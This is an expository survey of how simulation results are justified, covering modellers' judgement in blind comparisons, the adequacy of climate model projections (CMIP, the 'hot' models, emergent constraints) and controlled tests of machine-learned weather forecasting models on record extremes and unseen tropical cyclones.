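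Automatic methods take over some of this work. A statistical emulator, a fast imitation of the climate model fitted to a limited number of its runs, lets a computer try far more combinations of parameters than anyone could by hand. The modeller still has to choose the targets and specify in numbers how much each one matters and how large an error is tolerable. Hourdin and colleagues count this as an advantage, because it brings judgements into the open and lets other people repeat the procedure. They also warn against trusting the tool blindly, because it may improve the chosen scores by making some unmeasured process unrealistic, which an experienced modeller might have noticed but could not have written into the program beforehand. One method, history matching, reduces this danger by ruling out parameter values that give unacceptable results and keeping the rest, instead of picking a single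 best set.

### Several teams, one problem

Blind comparisons measure more directly how much modellers' choices affect results. The organisers give several teams the same information, withhold the real outcome, and then compare the teams' predictions with it.

In *Comparative Predictions of Discharge from an Artificial Catchment* (2009), Holländer and colleagues compared ten models' predictions of the water flowing out of Chicken Creek, a man-made catchment of six hectares in north-eastern Germany. The modellers received data on the catchment's soil and shape but no measurements of the outflow. Their predictions ranged from 19 to 346 millimetres of water a year, and none came close to the observed water balance over the full three years. The modellers mostly expected water to sink into the coarse soil and drain out underground, but a good deal of it ran off the surface. Holländer and colleagues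 concluded that the modellers' personal judgement was a major source of the differences between predictions, especially their assumptions about the soil and how wet it was at the start.

Tuning the models to measured flows could have hidden the modellers' different ideas about where the water went. At a later stage, the modellers visited the site, discussed their first attempts and could then buy extra data at a notional price. Holländer and colleagues judged that understanding the processes better could improve predictions as efficiently as more data. Because there were ten modellers, they treated this as a qualitative finding.

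Boyce and colleagues found similarly wide disagreement in a field where researchers have much more control over their materials. In *The Sandia Fracture Challenge* (2014), thirteen teams predicted how a crack would start and spread in a part with an unfamiliar shape, made from a common commercial alloy. Their methods ranged from simple engineering calculations to elaborate simulations at several scales. Some teams did better than others, and the results were strikingly inconsistent from team to team.

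Neither study shows exactly how much of the disagreement came from the people. The Chicken Creek modellers chose their own models, and the fracture teams their own methods, so the modeller and the model changed together. Suppose Anna predicts 100 millimetres with one program and Ben predicts 240 with another. Those two results don't show how much of the gap comes from the program and how much from the modeller. If each then runs the other's program, and Anna gets 140 and Ben 200, switching from Anna's program to Ben's adds 40 millimetres and switching from Anna to Ben adds 100. A comparison like this needs several modellers who are competent with every program, which is difficult when it can take years to learn one. Chicken Creek comes closer to separating the two effects than the fracture challenge does, because its organisers could trace large differences to particular assumptions the modellers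 had made.

### Trust in the modeller's craft

Some philosophers give the modeller's skill a central place in justifying simulations. *Outlines of a Pragmatic Theory of Truth and Error in Computer Simulation* (Christoph Hubig and Andreas Kaminski, 2017) and *The Science and Art of Simulation* (Michael Resch and colleagues, 2017) represent the view that people trust the modellers and their craft more than they trust the model. This view fits many findings from the interviews and surveys. Weapons designers knew that their codes left out some physics, and relied on colleagues who knew when that mattered. Climate modellers know that their treatment of clouds is approximate, and rely on people who have seen what each adjustment does. The view also explains why a scientist might accept a result from one group but question the same result from a group new to the program.

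Symons and Alvarado reply in *Epistemic Entitlements and the Practice of Computer Simulation* (2019) that this view doesn't distinguish scientists from people who believe in an oracle. Believers also trust skilled interpreters with long training, and may trust them more than they trust any single pronouncement. For Symons and Alvarado, trust in a simulation has to rest on empirical evidence, good engineering practice and established theory. Unlike the view they reject, reliabilism at least takes into account how often a process gives true results.

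A defender of craft can answer that modellers' judgement, unlike an oracle's, has been shaped by correction. Weapons designers made predictions, and explosions proved some of them wrong. This is a good answer for designers who worked through the years of testing, but it concedes the main point to Symons and Alvarado, because the justification now rests on the corrections. It also helps less with designers who trained after 1992, when testing ended. At Chicken Creek, trained modellers all missed the observed water balance, so training alone is a poor guarantee when the problem is unfamiliar.

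Tacit judgement can be tested by checking its results, even if the modeller can't put it into words. Suppose a modeller looks at 20 pairs of simulations and predicts which of each pair will better match measurements the modeller hasn't seen. Someone who guessed would get 16 or more right only about 0.6% of the time. An oracle's interpreter could take the same test. If the modeller passes and the interpreter does not, that is a reason to trust the modeller and not the interpreter, at least for similar simulations.

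Such a test needs outcomes that the modeller doesn't already know, which rules out the climate of the last century. Modellers can partly make up for this by recording, as they work, which targets they tuned to, which versions they dropped, and what they expected each change to do before they ran it. Published descriptions of models seldom include those expectations, which would show whether an expert had foreseen a result or only explained it afterwards. A second group could then start from the same code and targets and tune the model independently. If its projections were very different, users would learn how much the original result had depended on the first group's choices, even if neither group could fully explain its own.

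## Climate models judged projection by projection

A climate model can be adequate for one question and inadequate for another. Governments ask the same models very different questions, from what caused past warming to how much rain a river basin will get in 60 years. They also use the projections now to design sea walls and set emissions targets. If two groups tuned the same model independently and got different projections for 2100, governments could not wait until 2100 to choose between them.

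### Why nobody can test a projection directly

A climate projection predicts how the climate would change under a particular scenario, meaning a possible future course of greenhouse gases and other influences. Scientists use several scenarios, from steep cuts in emissions to rapid growth. At most one will happen, so most projections describe a world that nobody will observe. A projection for the scenario that does happen can be checked only decades after people have made decisions based on it. The older projections that can already be checked have mostly done well, but they were projections of global average temperature.

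Climate projections describe the statistics of weather over several decades, not the weather on a given day, so they can be reliable even though chaos makes weather forecasts unreliable after a couple of weeks. But chaos makes projections harder to test, because the climate also drifts by itself, for instance when the oceans take up more heat in some years than in others. Scientists call this internal variability. Suppose a modeller runs one model many times from slightly different starting points, and a region's warming ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 °C per decade across the runs. If the real region then warms by 0.15 °C per decade, the model may still be right, because there is only one real-world run and its warming falls within the model's range.

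### What a match with the past can support

The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd argued in 2009 that climate models are confirmed when their output fits observations. Parker (2009), in *Confirmation and adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling*, replied that a good fit might instead be evidence that a model is adequate for a particular purpose. To judge whether a model can project warming to within, say, half a degree, evaluators then have to know how closely such a model should match the last century's climate, and in which respects. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Science* explains, this can be hard to know, because a simplification or tuned formula that works in today's climate may work differently in a warmer one.

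Baumberger, Knutti and Hirsch Hadorn (2017), in *Building confidence in climate model projections*, make a similar complaint about normal practice. Modellers usually report how well a model fits observations and agrees with other models, but these scores are little help in judging whether it is adequate for projecting the future. Baumberger and colleagues want evaluators to also state openly how far background knowledge, such as physical theory, supports the model. Together, the three considerations give reasons to believe a model is adequate, which further information can strengthen, but they can't guarantee that it is.

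The projection that land will warm about 50% more than the oceans has all three kinds of support. Observations already show the difference, models from different groups agree on it, and it has a physical explanation. A wet surface loses much of its extra energy by evaporating water, which dry land can't do. Observations alone would not show that the difference will last, but the explanation gives reason to expect it to, because the cause will still be present in a warmer world. Agreement among the models makes it less likely that the result depends on one group's grid or cloud formula. The case is much weaker for a projection of summer rainfall in one valley, where a model might match the past average even though scientists are unsure which processes will change it.

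### How much agreement among models counts

Most major modelling centres take part in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), simulating the same past periods and future scenarios. The IPCC bases much of its assessment of future climate on the latest round, which typically includes a few dozen models. How much weight the models' agreement deserves depends on how the models relate to the real climate. *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* (2017) describes two common assumptions about this relationship.

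One assumption is that each model gives the truth plus an error of its own. If the errors are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, the average of n models has an error of about

σ / √n

so 100 models with errors of about 1 °C would together be accurate to 0.1 °C. Centres could then make projections as precise as they liked just by building more models, which is hard to believe when models share code and simplifications. The other assumption treats the Earth as if it were one more model from the same collection. Adding models then doesn't shrink the uncertainty below the spread between them, but the real climate may still differ from all of them in the same direction.

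The IPCC has normally used a cruder method. It fits a bell-shaped curve to the models' results and takes the middle 90% as its range, but calls that range only "likely", meaning that it has at least a 66% chance of containing the true change. For one moderately high scenario, its 2013 report gave a likely warming of 1.4 to 3.1 °C by the end of the century. The lower probability allows for some of the error the models share, though the choice of 66% is a matter of judgement.

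For yes-or-no questions, such as whether a place will get wetter, Parker (2024), in *Climate Science*, compares the models to voters. If 11 independent voters each have a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 75% of the time, and adding voters raises that figure. If each has only a 45% chance, the majority is right about 37% of the time, and adding voters lowers it. Models could easily fall below 50% when the true change is close to the threshold, because even a small shared error could put many of them on the wrong side. The models are also not independent. Studies of their common errors suggest that a whole CMIP collection may be equivalent to only about a dozen independent models.

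Agreement can still help, because it is evidence about how reliable the models are. Suppose ten independent models might each be right 95%, 50% or 5% of the time on questions of a certain type. At least nine of them will agree about 91% of the time if they are very reliable or very unreliable, but only about 2% of the time if they are guessing. An evaluator who starts with probabilities of 45% for very reliable, 45% for guessing and 10% for very unreliable should change these to about 80%, 2% and 18% after seeing at least nine models agree. The agreement nearly rules out guessing, but the evaluator needs physics or observations to tell whether the models are nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

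Philosophers disagree about how easily evaluators can rule out the possibility that models are usually wrong on a given type of question. Corey Dethier argues that, without specific evidence to the contrary, it is reasonable to assume that models do better than chance on yes-or-no questions, because years of scrutiny would probably have exposed any type they usually got wrong. Parker has argued that this assumption is often hard to justify. Dethier's argument is strongest where there are plenty of observations to reveal such errors, so it is weaker for many questions about the late twenty-first century. Parker also notes that near-unanimous agreement among models tends to occur on questions that scientists could already answer with confidence, such as whether most places will warm.

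### The hot models

In the sixth round of the comparison, CMIP6, some models that looked good in general gave values that few scientists believed for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide. For decades scientists had thought that it probably lay between 1.5 and 4.5 °C. According to *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022), an article by climate scientists in Carbon Brief, 27% of the CMIP6 models had a higher sensitivity than any model in the previous round, and 18% were above 5 °C. Meanwhile, evidence from recent warming, ancient climates and the physics of individual processes narrowed the range, and the IPCC's 2021 report put the likely sensitivity at 2.5 to 4 °C.

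The hot models did well on the usual comparisons with past climate, and scientists considered them an improvement on earlier models. Parker argues that this seems puzzling because people tend to judge models by their overall match with the target. A model can have a good average score across many variables and still do poorly on the one that matters for a particular purpose.

Several groups therefore ran tests suited to that purpose. One compared simulated and observed warming from 1981 to 2017, when greenhouse gases rose a lot but other influences on the climate changed little. A model that responds too strongly to greenhouse gases should have warmed too fast over those years, and many of the hot models did. The hot models tested on the last ice age also had trouble reproducing its climate.

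Scientists chose these tests after seeing projections they found implausible, which would normally be suspect. But the tests also applied to cooler models, and scientists had a physical reason to connect them with future warming. Passing the tests is weaker evidence than failing them because some centres tune their models to past warming.

The IPCC then departed from its usual practice of weighting all models equally. For global temperature, it averaged the results of three studies that gave less weight to models that fitted past warming poorly. It combined these with results from an emulator, a much simpler model set up to agree with the evidence on sensitivity. For the highest-emissions scenario, this gave a warming of 2.4 to 4.8 °C between 1995–2014 and 2081–2100, a range the IPCC judged at least 90% likely to be right. Carbon Brief calculates that the central estimates for 2100 were 0.2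 to 0.7 °C lower than the plain average of the CMIP6 models, depending on the scenario, which amounts to 15 to 29% less warming from 2015–2020 onwards.

The IPCC treated ocean warming and sea level in a similar way but weighted the models equally for most other variables, including rainfall, because it had no comparably well-supported alternative. This fits the adequacy view, but it left researchers studying crops or heatwaves in 2080 without weighted projections, and the plain average of the models would exaggerate the warming.

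A Carbon Brief article suggests two ways round this. Researchers can drop models whose transient climate response, the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled after a steady rise, is outside the IPCC's likely range of 1.4 to 2.2 °C. This removes about 40% of the models but closely reproduces the IPCC's global temperatures. Or they can keep all the models and compare their results at 2 °C of warming, whenever each model reaches it, rather than in a fixed year such as 2080. A hot model reaches 2 °C too early, but its projection of conditions at that level may be as good as any other model's. The method is less suitable for things that depend on how fast the world warms, and planners still need a separate estimate of when warming will reach 2 °C.

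### Using today's climate to narrow the range

The tests on hot models used past warming to judge future warming. An emergent constraint extends this idea to other measurable features of the present climate. Researchers look across a collection of models for a feature that correlates with a projected change, preferably because the same physical process controls both. They then measure that feature in the real world and give less weight to models that simulate it poorly.

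In an early example, Alex Hall and Xin Qu studied how melting snow causes further warming by exposing darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight. This happens every spring, and it will also happen over the coming century as snow cover shrinks. Models with a strong effect in spring tend to have a strong effect in the long run, so measuring the spring effect helps scientists estimate the long-term one.

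Suppose that in a set of models the future warming follows

warming = 1.5 + 0.5x

where x is some measurable feature of the present climate. The models have values of x from 1 to 5, so they project between 2 and 4 °C. If the measured value is 2.4, the best estimate is 2.7 °C. If the measurement has a standard error of 0.4, it contributes 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2 °C, of uncertainty. If the models also scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.15 °C, the total is √(0.2² + 0.15²), or 0.25 °C. The constraint has cut a range of 2 °C to about 1 °C, counting two standard deviations either side.

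But this works only if the real climate lies near the same line. If every model represents a process with much the same simplified formula, the points may line up because of that formula. The constraint will then look strongest where the models are most alike, and it could badly understate the uncertainty. Researchers can also search through hundreds of measurable features and find some that line up by chance. A physical explanation that they can test separately helps with both problems.

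Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017), in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, deal with poor performance and shared ancestry together. Model i gets a weight proportional to

exp(−D_i² / σ_D²) / (1 + Σ exp(−S_ij² / σ_S²))

where D_i is the model's distance from observations, S_ij is its distance from another model j, and the sum runs over all the other models. The two σ values set how quickly the weights change with distance. A model with D_i equal to σ_D gets 37% of the weight of a perfect one. Two identical copies are at zero distance from each other, so each gets half a vote. Researchers still have to choose the σ values and decide which observations count towards D, and different reasonable choices can produce different projections.

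Researchers can test a method of constraining climate projections by treating one model as reality. They set that model aside, use its simulated past as the observations, and apply the method to the remaining models. They then compare the result with the chosen model's projected future, which is already known. By repeating this with each model in turn, they can see, for instance, whether ranges that should contain the answer 90% of the time do so. *Assessing observational constraints on future European climate in an out-of-sample framework*, by O'Reilly, Brunner and colleagues, tested five methods of constraining regional projections on cases kept apart from those used to develop them.

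Climate scientists can test a projection method by treating one model's output as reality and checking how well the method predicts it from other models. This is the closest they can come today to checking a projection for 2100. The test can show that a method is overconfident even when applied to models, but it can't show that the method works for the Earth, because the model treated as reality shares many simplifications with the others, and the Earth has none of them.

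### Whether models show only what is possible

Katzav thinks these methods can't solve the basic problem. Katzav's *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science* restates an argument from 2014. To judge what a model's successes and failures imply for its projections, an evaluator needs to know how an error in, say, the model's ocean currents would affect its projection for 2100. But the main tools for quantifying that effect are climate models, which are what the evaluator is trying to judge. Probabilities based on the models may therefore be unreliable, to a degree that nobody can measure.

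Katzav's main example is the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm water north. Models from around 2010 could simulate its collapse this century only if modellers added about ten times as much fresh water as scientists think caused such collapses in the past. The models may therefore make the circulation too stable, and their success with twentieth-century temperatures does not remove this worry. If they all share this error, their agreement that the circulation will survive is not good evidence that it will.

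Katzav concludes that scientists should usually ask of a projection only whether it is a real possibility. This means roughly that it fits what we know about how the climate basically works and that we don't know it to be false. Possibilities then combine by a different rule from probabilities. If Π measures how possible something is, from 0 to 1, then

Π(A or B) = the larger of Π(A) and Π(B)

and extra models don't add up. If one sound model shows that 3 °C of warming is fully possible, 20 more that agree leave it exactly as possible as before.

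Parker replies that revealing real possibilities is itself a purpose. Evaluators can ask whether a model is adequate for that purpose, and they can often answer more confidently than when they ask whether it can predict warming to within a stated margin. This reply preserves the adequacy view but doesn't refute Katzav's main claim, because that claim is about which purposes climate models can achieve.

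*Against possibilist interpretations of climate models* (Dethier 2023) challenges the claim itself, arguing that false assumptions don't by themselves make a model unreliable, so critics have to give specific reasons for distrusting each estimate. Katzav replies that the argument didn't rest on false assumptions as such, and that specific reasons for distrust apply widely because models have trouble with internal variability and clouds. Others object that a list of possibilities is of little use to people making decisions. Someone building a sea wall has to balance its cost against the chance that the sea will rise above it, and "possible" could mean one chance in two or one in a thousand.

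Katzav's argument is strong for the Atlantic circulation but weaker for global temperature, because scientists can estimate sensitivity from past warming and ancient climates while relying much less on the big climate models. Katzav objects that unknown hypotheses might explain this evidence equally well. That is true, but the same objection would count against a great many probabilities in science. The objection to giving hot models less weight is stronger. If a collection of models already covers the extremes poorly, removing its most extreme members could hide a real danger. Scientists writing in Carbon Brief partly agree. They put the chance of a sensitivity above 5 °C at more than 5%, and they recommend using the hot models to study unlikely but severe outcomes.

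The IPCC has sometimes combined the two approaches. For its highest scenario, the 2013 report gave a likely sea-level rise of 0.52 to 0.98 m by 2100. It also considered a further rise of a few tenths of a metre from poorly understood ice loss, but gave no precise probability of exceeding the likely range.

### One set of models, different verdicts

Climate models have their strongest case in attribution, the work of finding out what caused past warming. Scientists simulate the pattern of change that each influence would produce alone, called its fingerprint, and look for the mixture that best fits the observations:

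observed change = β₁ × (greenhouse gas pattern) + β₂ × (pattern of other influences) + remainder

They then check that internal variability could account for the remainder. The fit adjusts the size of each pattern, so a model can be too sensitive and still be adequate for this purpose. If its greenhouse gas pattern contains 1.5 °C of warming where the real effect was 1 °C, the fit can set β₁ to about 0.67.

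The question is also fairly undemanding. The IPCC's 2013 report gave a probability of more than 95% that human activity caused over half of the warming since 1950, but it did not try to give the exact share. The models' estimate of internal variability is a possible weak point. Katzav has argued that scientists had not tested it severely enough to support this conclusion. But the 2013 report found that the warming would be too large for internal variability to explain even if models underestimated that variability by a factor of three. Dethier also argues from recent research that such errors would not change the estimated human share much.

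Projecting global temperature is more demanding because the size of the response matters. Combined with other evidence, the models can support a warming range such as 2.4 to 4.8 °C under a given scenario, but not a claim that warming will be 3.6 °C rather than 3.4 °C.

Regional rainfall is even harder to project. In its 2021 maps, the IPCC marked a change at a given place as robust only if at least 80% of the models projected the same direction of change and at least 66% projected a change larger than normal variability. Many places met this standard for temperature, but far fewer for rainfall. A global model's grid points may be 100 km apart, too far to represent a mountain range properly. Researchers can add detail with a finer regional model, or with statistical links between a global model's results and local weather. But the regional model takes the conditions at its edges from the global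 model, along with their errors, and statistical links from the past may not hold in future. Frigg and Smith (2015) argue that there is little reason to expect later processing to correct the errors that all current models share. They doubt that anyone can yet make trustworthy, detailed probability forecasts for the end of the century.

Katzav cites 2024 research finding that models with better simulations of recent global warming do not necessarily give better projections of regional rainfall. Drought risk in the North American south-west is also highly uncertain, but the uncertainty has little to do with the models' climate sensitivity, so excluding the most sensitive models would not reduce it much.

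The quality of regional projections also depends on who builds the models. Parker points out that most modelling groups are in rich northern countries and often prioritize their own regions, so poorer countries may get less reliable information about their future. Where probabilities can't be estimated, planners can sometimes use a model for a less ambitious purpose. For example, researchers can simulate a storm that a town remembers, but with the warmer seas of a possible future. If the simulated storm brings 40% more rain, planners learn what the town might have to cope with, though not how likely that is.

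Since about 1980, the western tropical Pacific has warmed while the eastern part has warmed little or even cooled, but most models simulate at least as much warming in the east. Internal variability may explain some of the difference, in which case that part should eventually reverse. But the models may also share an error in how the ocean responds to greenhouse gases. Until scientists know which, the models' agreement is poor evidence about future trends there.

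Pacific temperatures affect global warming over years to decades, so the problem extends beyond the Pacific. Global temperature rose little between the late 1990s and the early 2010s. Yu Kosaka and Shang-Ping Xie showed in 2013 that a model reproduced this slowdown well when they forced temperatures in a small part of its Pacific to match observations. They concluded that Pacific variability had caused the slowdown. Other scientists considered this conclusion too hasty, and later research suggested that changes in outside influences also played a substantial role. The Pacific pattern could also have affected the test that identified the hot models. If the pattern held back global warming for part of the period from 1981 to 2017 and turns out to be temporary, the test overstated those models' error somewhat.

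Some scientists want to pool money and expertise to build models with cells about a kilometre wide, which could simulate storms directly instead of using a parameterisation. Halving the width of the cells quadruples their number and usually halves the time step, so the computation grows about eightfold. Going from 100 km to 1 km multiplies it by 100³, or a million. With the computation needed for one run at 1 km, a centre could do about a thousand at 10 km. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that other scientists therefore prefer cells of 10 to 50 km, made feasible partly by machine learning, so that they can run enough simulations to explore the uncertainty.

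The choice between a few very detailed runs and many coarser ones depends on the purpose. An engineer who needs to know how hard it can rain in an hour may get more from the detailed runs, while someone estimating the chance of a rare dry decade needs many runs. Finer grid cells also won't lengthen the record of observations or show which past successes matter for a given projection. Scientists assessing the next round of models, CMIP7, will still have to decide for each variable whether to weight every model equally.

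## Controlled tests of machine-learned weather and climate simulators

Machine learning may ease the trade-off between running a few detailed simulations and many coarse ones. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) report in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* that a trained weather model runs 10,000 to 100,000 times as fast as a leading physics-based one. Such a model is a machine-learned simulator, which means that its rule for moving from one state to the next comes from fitting data rather than from physical equations. ECMWF and other centres already use learned models in their daily forecasting, and the models score very well on ordinary weather. Their behaviour in weather unlike any in their training data is harder to predict, and several groups have designed experiments to test it.

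### How a learned weather model works

Most of these models learn from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. ECMWF made it by combining old observations with a physics-based model, which fills the gaps between them, so it gives a complete state of the atmosphere every few hours on a grid of about 28 km. Developers use it to fit a rule of the form

x(t + Δt) = M(x(t), θ)

where x(t) is the state of the atmosphere at time t, Δt is a step of usually six hours, M is a neural network and θ stands for the millions of adjustable numbers inside it. A training program gives the network a past state, compares the output with the state six hours later, and adjusts θ to shrink the difference. It does this over and over, for nearly four decades of weather.

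To make a forecast, a user gives the network today's weather and then feeds each output back in as the next input. A ten-day forecast takes 40 six-hour steps, and errors can build up. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) describes how three well-known models deal with this. GraphCast takes six-hour steps throughout. Pangu-Weather has separate networks for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, so it can forecast three days ahead in three steps. FuXi switches between three networks, each adjusted for a different part of a 15-day forecast.

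Physics-based models offer some evidence of reliability before anyone runs them, because their equations express laws, such as conservation of mass, that also hold in storms nobody has seen. A learned model has no such equations to check its program against, and nothing in its design forces its wind and pressure to be physically consistent. It learns some physics from ERA5, but only as patterns in the data. Evaluators therefore depend on tests of its output, and because a good record in familiar conditions is weak evidence of skill in new ones, the most useful tests deliberately go beyond the training data.

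### The dispute over record-breaking weather

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast. It counts a record whenever the temperature or wind in a land grid cell outside Antarctica went beyond every ERA5 value for that cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can break records in thousands of neighbouring cells, so there were far fewer separate events.

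Across all the weather of 2020, the learned models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. For record-breaking events alone, HRES did better at almost every lead time, most clearly in the first five days, and the results for 2018 were similar. The learned models forecast too few records and underestimated those that occurred, by an amount that grew almost linearly with the margin by which the old record was broken. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that the forecasts were implicitly capped near the most extreme values in the training data. In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke concluded that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

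Critics object to scoring forecasts only on occasions when a record fell, because this can make a good forecast look biased. Suppose that on many summer days the best available information gives an expected temperature of 38 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the record is 40 °C. The forecast with the smallest average squared error is 38 °C. The record falls on about 16% of these days, and the temperature on those days averages 41.1 °C, so the forecast looks about 3 °C too low. If the evaluator keeps only days above 42 °C, it looks nearly 5 °C too low. A forecaster who added 3 °C to every forecast would do very well on the record days but would predict a record every day. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma.

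These learned models were trained to keep average errors small, which pulls their forecasts towards the middle of the possible outcomes. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that if the models understate events more the further those events exceed the record, this does not prove that their forecasts have a cap.

That argument accounts for the learned models' growing error, but it doesn't fully account for HRES's greater accuracy. In the invented case, a single physical run drawn at random from the same range of outcomes would also average 38 °C, but its scatter would raise its typical error on record days to about 3.8 °C, against 3.2 °C for the forecast of the mean. HRES must have had some further advantage, such as better information about the next few days or a tendency to forecast temperatures that are too high. Zhang and colleagues also anticipated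 the objection and repeated the comparison on cases where both HRES and a version of GraphCast had forecast a record. HRES was still more accurate.

### The same forecasts under different scores

In their June 2026 paper, Biegert and colleagues instead used each model's forecasts and the outcomes for 2020 to convert every single-number forecast into a set of probabilities. If a model's forecasts are usually too low, for example, a forecast of 38 °C might become a substantial chance of more than 40 °C. They then scored the probabilities on all days, but only for values beyond the record. GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, type of monthly record and range. But the conversion used the same year's outcomes that it was scored on, so the result shows how much information the forecasts contained, not how accurate they were for anyone who used them at the time.

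Zhang then joined some of these critics for a direct comparison. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, took HRES, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a newer learned model called Aurora, started all four from the same ECMWF estimates of the weather in 2022, and checked them against the same estimates. When they scored only the records that occurred, HRES generally won, as before. When they first converted the forecasts to probabilities, no model won consistently. They also tried a score that counts every day but ignores differences below the record. For heat it is

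score = (y − t)₊² − (x − t)₊² − 2(y − x)(x − t)₊

where x is the forecast, y the outcome, t the old record, and the subscript + turns negative numbers into zero. Lower is better. If the forecast is 2 °C below the record and the temperature ends up 2 °C above it, the score is 4. If the forecast is 2 °C above and the temperature ends up 2 °C below, the score is 12. A false alarm therefore costs three times as much as an equally large miss, and on this score HRES did worst at the longer ranges.

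The reason is clear from the counts in the table, which converts the October paper's rates for forecasts one to ten days ahead into numbers per 100 heat records that occurred.

| Model | Records caught | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES misses 26 fewer records than Aurora but raises 88 more false alarms. It is the better choice for anyone who loses more than about 3.3 times as much from a missed record as from a false alarm. That may well include a city that can open cool rooms cheaply, but may not include a factory that has to stop production. HRES clearly over-forecasts heat records, which improves its score when only records that occurred are counted. It forecasts about as many cold and wind records as occur, so over-forecasting can't fully explain its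 performance on those.

A user who knows that Aurora's forecasts are too low on hot days could also issue a warning whenever the forecast comes within a degree of the record. This would catch more records but cause more false alarms. Biegert and colleagues found that the four models contained roughly the same information about coming records, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind, and differed mainly in how well the size of their forecasts matched the outcomes. A user with enough past forecasts can correct much of this mismatch.

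### Forecasts that give probabilities

Many weather services avoid the awkwardness of single-number forecasts by using an ensemble, a set of slightly varied runs such as ECMWF's. Learned models can produce ensembles too. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared two of them, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for 2022. They used the Brier score, the average of

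(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability of a record, and o is 1 if the record falls and 0 if it doesn't. This counts misses and false alarms alike, and forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. For heat records three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 24% better than the physics-based ensemble and GenCast 21% better.

Depending on the range, 39 to 45% of records lay above all 50 runs of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21% for GenCast. A simple statistical correction for the physics-based ensemble's usual errors reduced its figure to between 9 and 16%. The method of use mattered a lot, as it did for the town that subtracted 0.4 m from its surge forecasts. The correction also improved the ensemble's Brier score by 14%, but this closed only part of the gap.

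These results depend on which estimate of the weather counts as true. ECMWF's operational estimates contained 795,818 heat records in 2022 and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Developers had adjusted the two learned ensembles to the operational estimates. When scored against ERA5, these ensembles lost most of their lead, and for records at midnight UTC, when it is night over most land, they had worse Brier scores than the physics-based ensemble. An earlier GenCast, trained only on ERA5 and tested on 2020, clearly beat the physics-based ensemble when scored against ERA5 but came last when scored against the operational estimates.

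Wessel and colleagues therefore also used thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 beat the physics-based ensemble by 10% three days ahead and by 19% three and a half days ahead. GenCast beat the ensemble by 7% and 16%. This is the best evidence in the dispute, because developers hadn't trained either model directly on station readings. But the comparison covers only one variable in one year, and ECMWF has since given its ensemble a finer grid.

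Van Velthoven and colleagues tested forecasts further beyond the old records. They measured a record's depth by dividing its margin over the old one by the usual year-to-year variation in that month's extreme. They compared four learned ensembles with the physics-based one for 2022, using a score that covers both the chance of a record and its size. For heat two days ahead, the learned ensembles' advantage rose from 18 to 34% at the old record to 55 to 62% at a depth of two, which looks like the opposite of what a cap would produce.

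But only 28 cases of heat reached that depth, each a single grid cell at a single time, and some probably belonged to the same heatwave. The physics-based ensemble forecast such deep records about eight times as often as they occurred, so the learned ensembles gained a lot just by not forecasting them. With the threshold set at the old record, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement for heat came from cases where no record fell. Where one did fall, its forecasts were 3% worse than the physics-based ensemble's, and 18% worse at a depth of two. A mismatch between the physics-based ensemble's climate and that of ERA5, which defined the records, may also explain some of that ensemble's errors.

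The learned ensembles' gains for cold at that depth came from the records themselves. WeatherNext 2's average penalty on them was about half that of the physics-based ensemble. Results for wind were mixed, and a small version of GenCast did worse than the physics-based ensemble throughout. When Van Velthoven and colleagues reexamined the single-number forecasts for 2020, the ranking for temperature often reversed when they changed the reference data. HRES still had smaller errors on observed wind records whichever reference they used.

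Current evidence gives a weather service good reason to use a learned ensemble for probabilities of record heat a few days ahead, but less reason to use one for predicting how strong the wind will be in a record storm. Neither result shows how a learned model would perform in weather that is unprecedented everywhere, because local records may be ordinary elsewhere. A record July temperature in one valley may be common in a neighboring country, and a model trained on global data has many such temperatures in its training set.

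### Taking the strongest storms out of training

Sun and colleagues made strong tropical cyclones new to a model by removing them from its training data. They used FourCastNet, an early learned model that takes relatively little compute to train, and removed every moment at which the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above. A control set left out the same amount of data but kept the strong storms. Two other sets left out the strong storms only in the western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic, and a fifth contained all the data. The team trained five networks on each set, starting from different random values.

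The researchers tested all 25 networks on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. The networks trained with strong storms forecast the drop in pressure fairly well, though they usually underestimated it slightly. Those trained without strong storms forecast pressures that barely fell below 980 hectopascals, while the real storms went below 970. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day, every forecast from this second group had the storm weakening at first. When forecasts started from a storm already stronger than any in training, the networks predicted that it would weaken towards the intensities in their training data.

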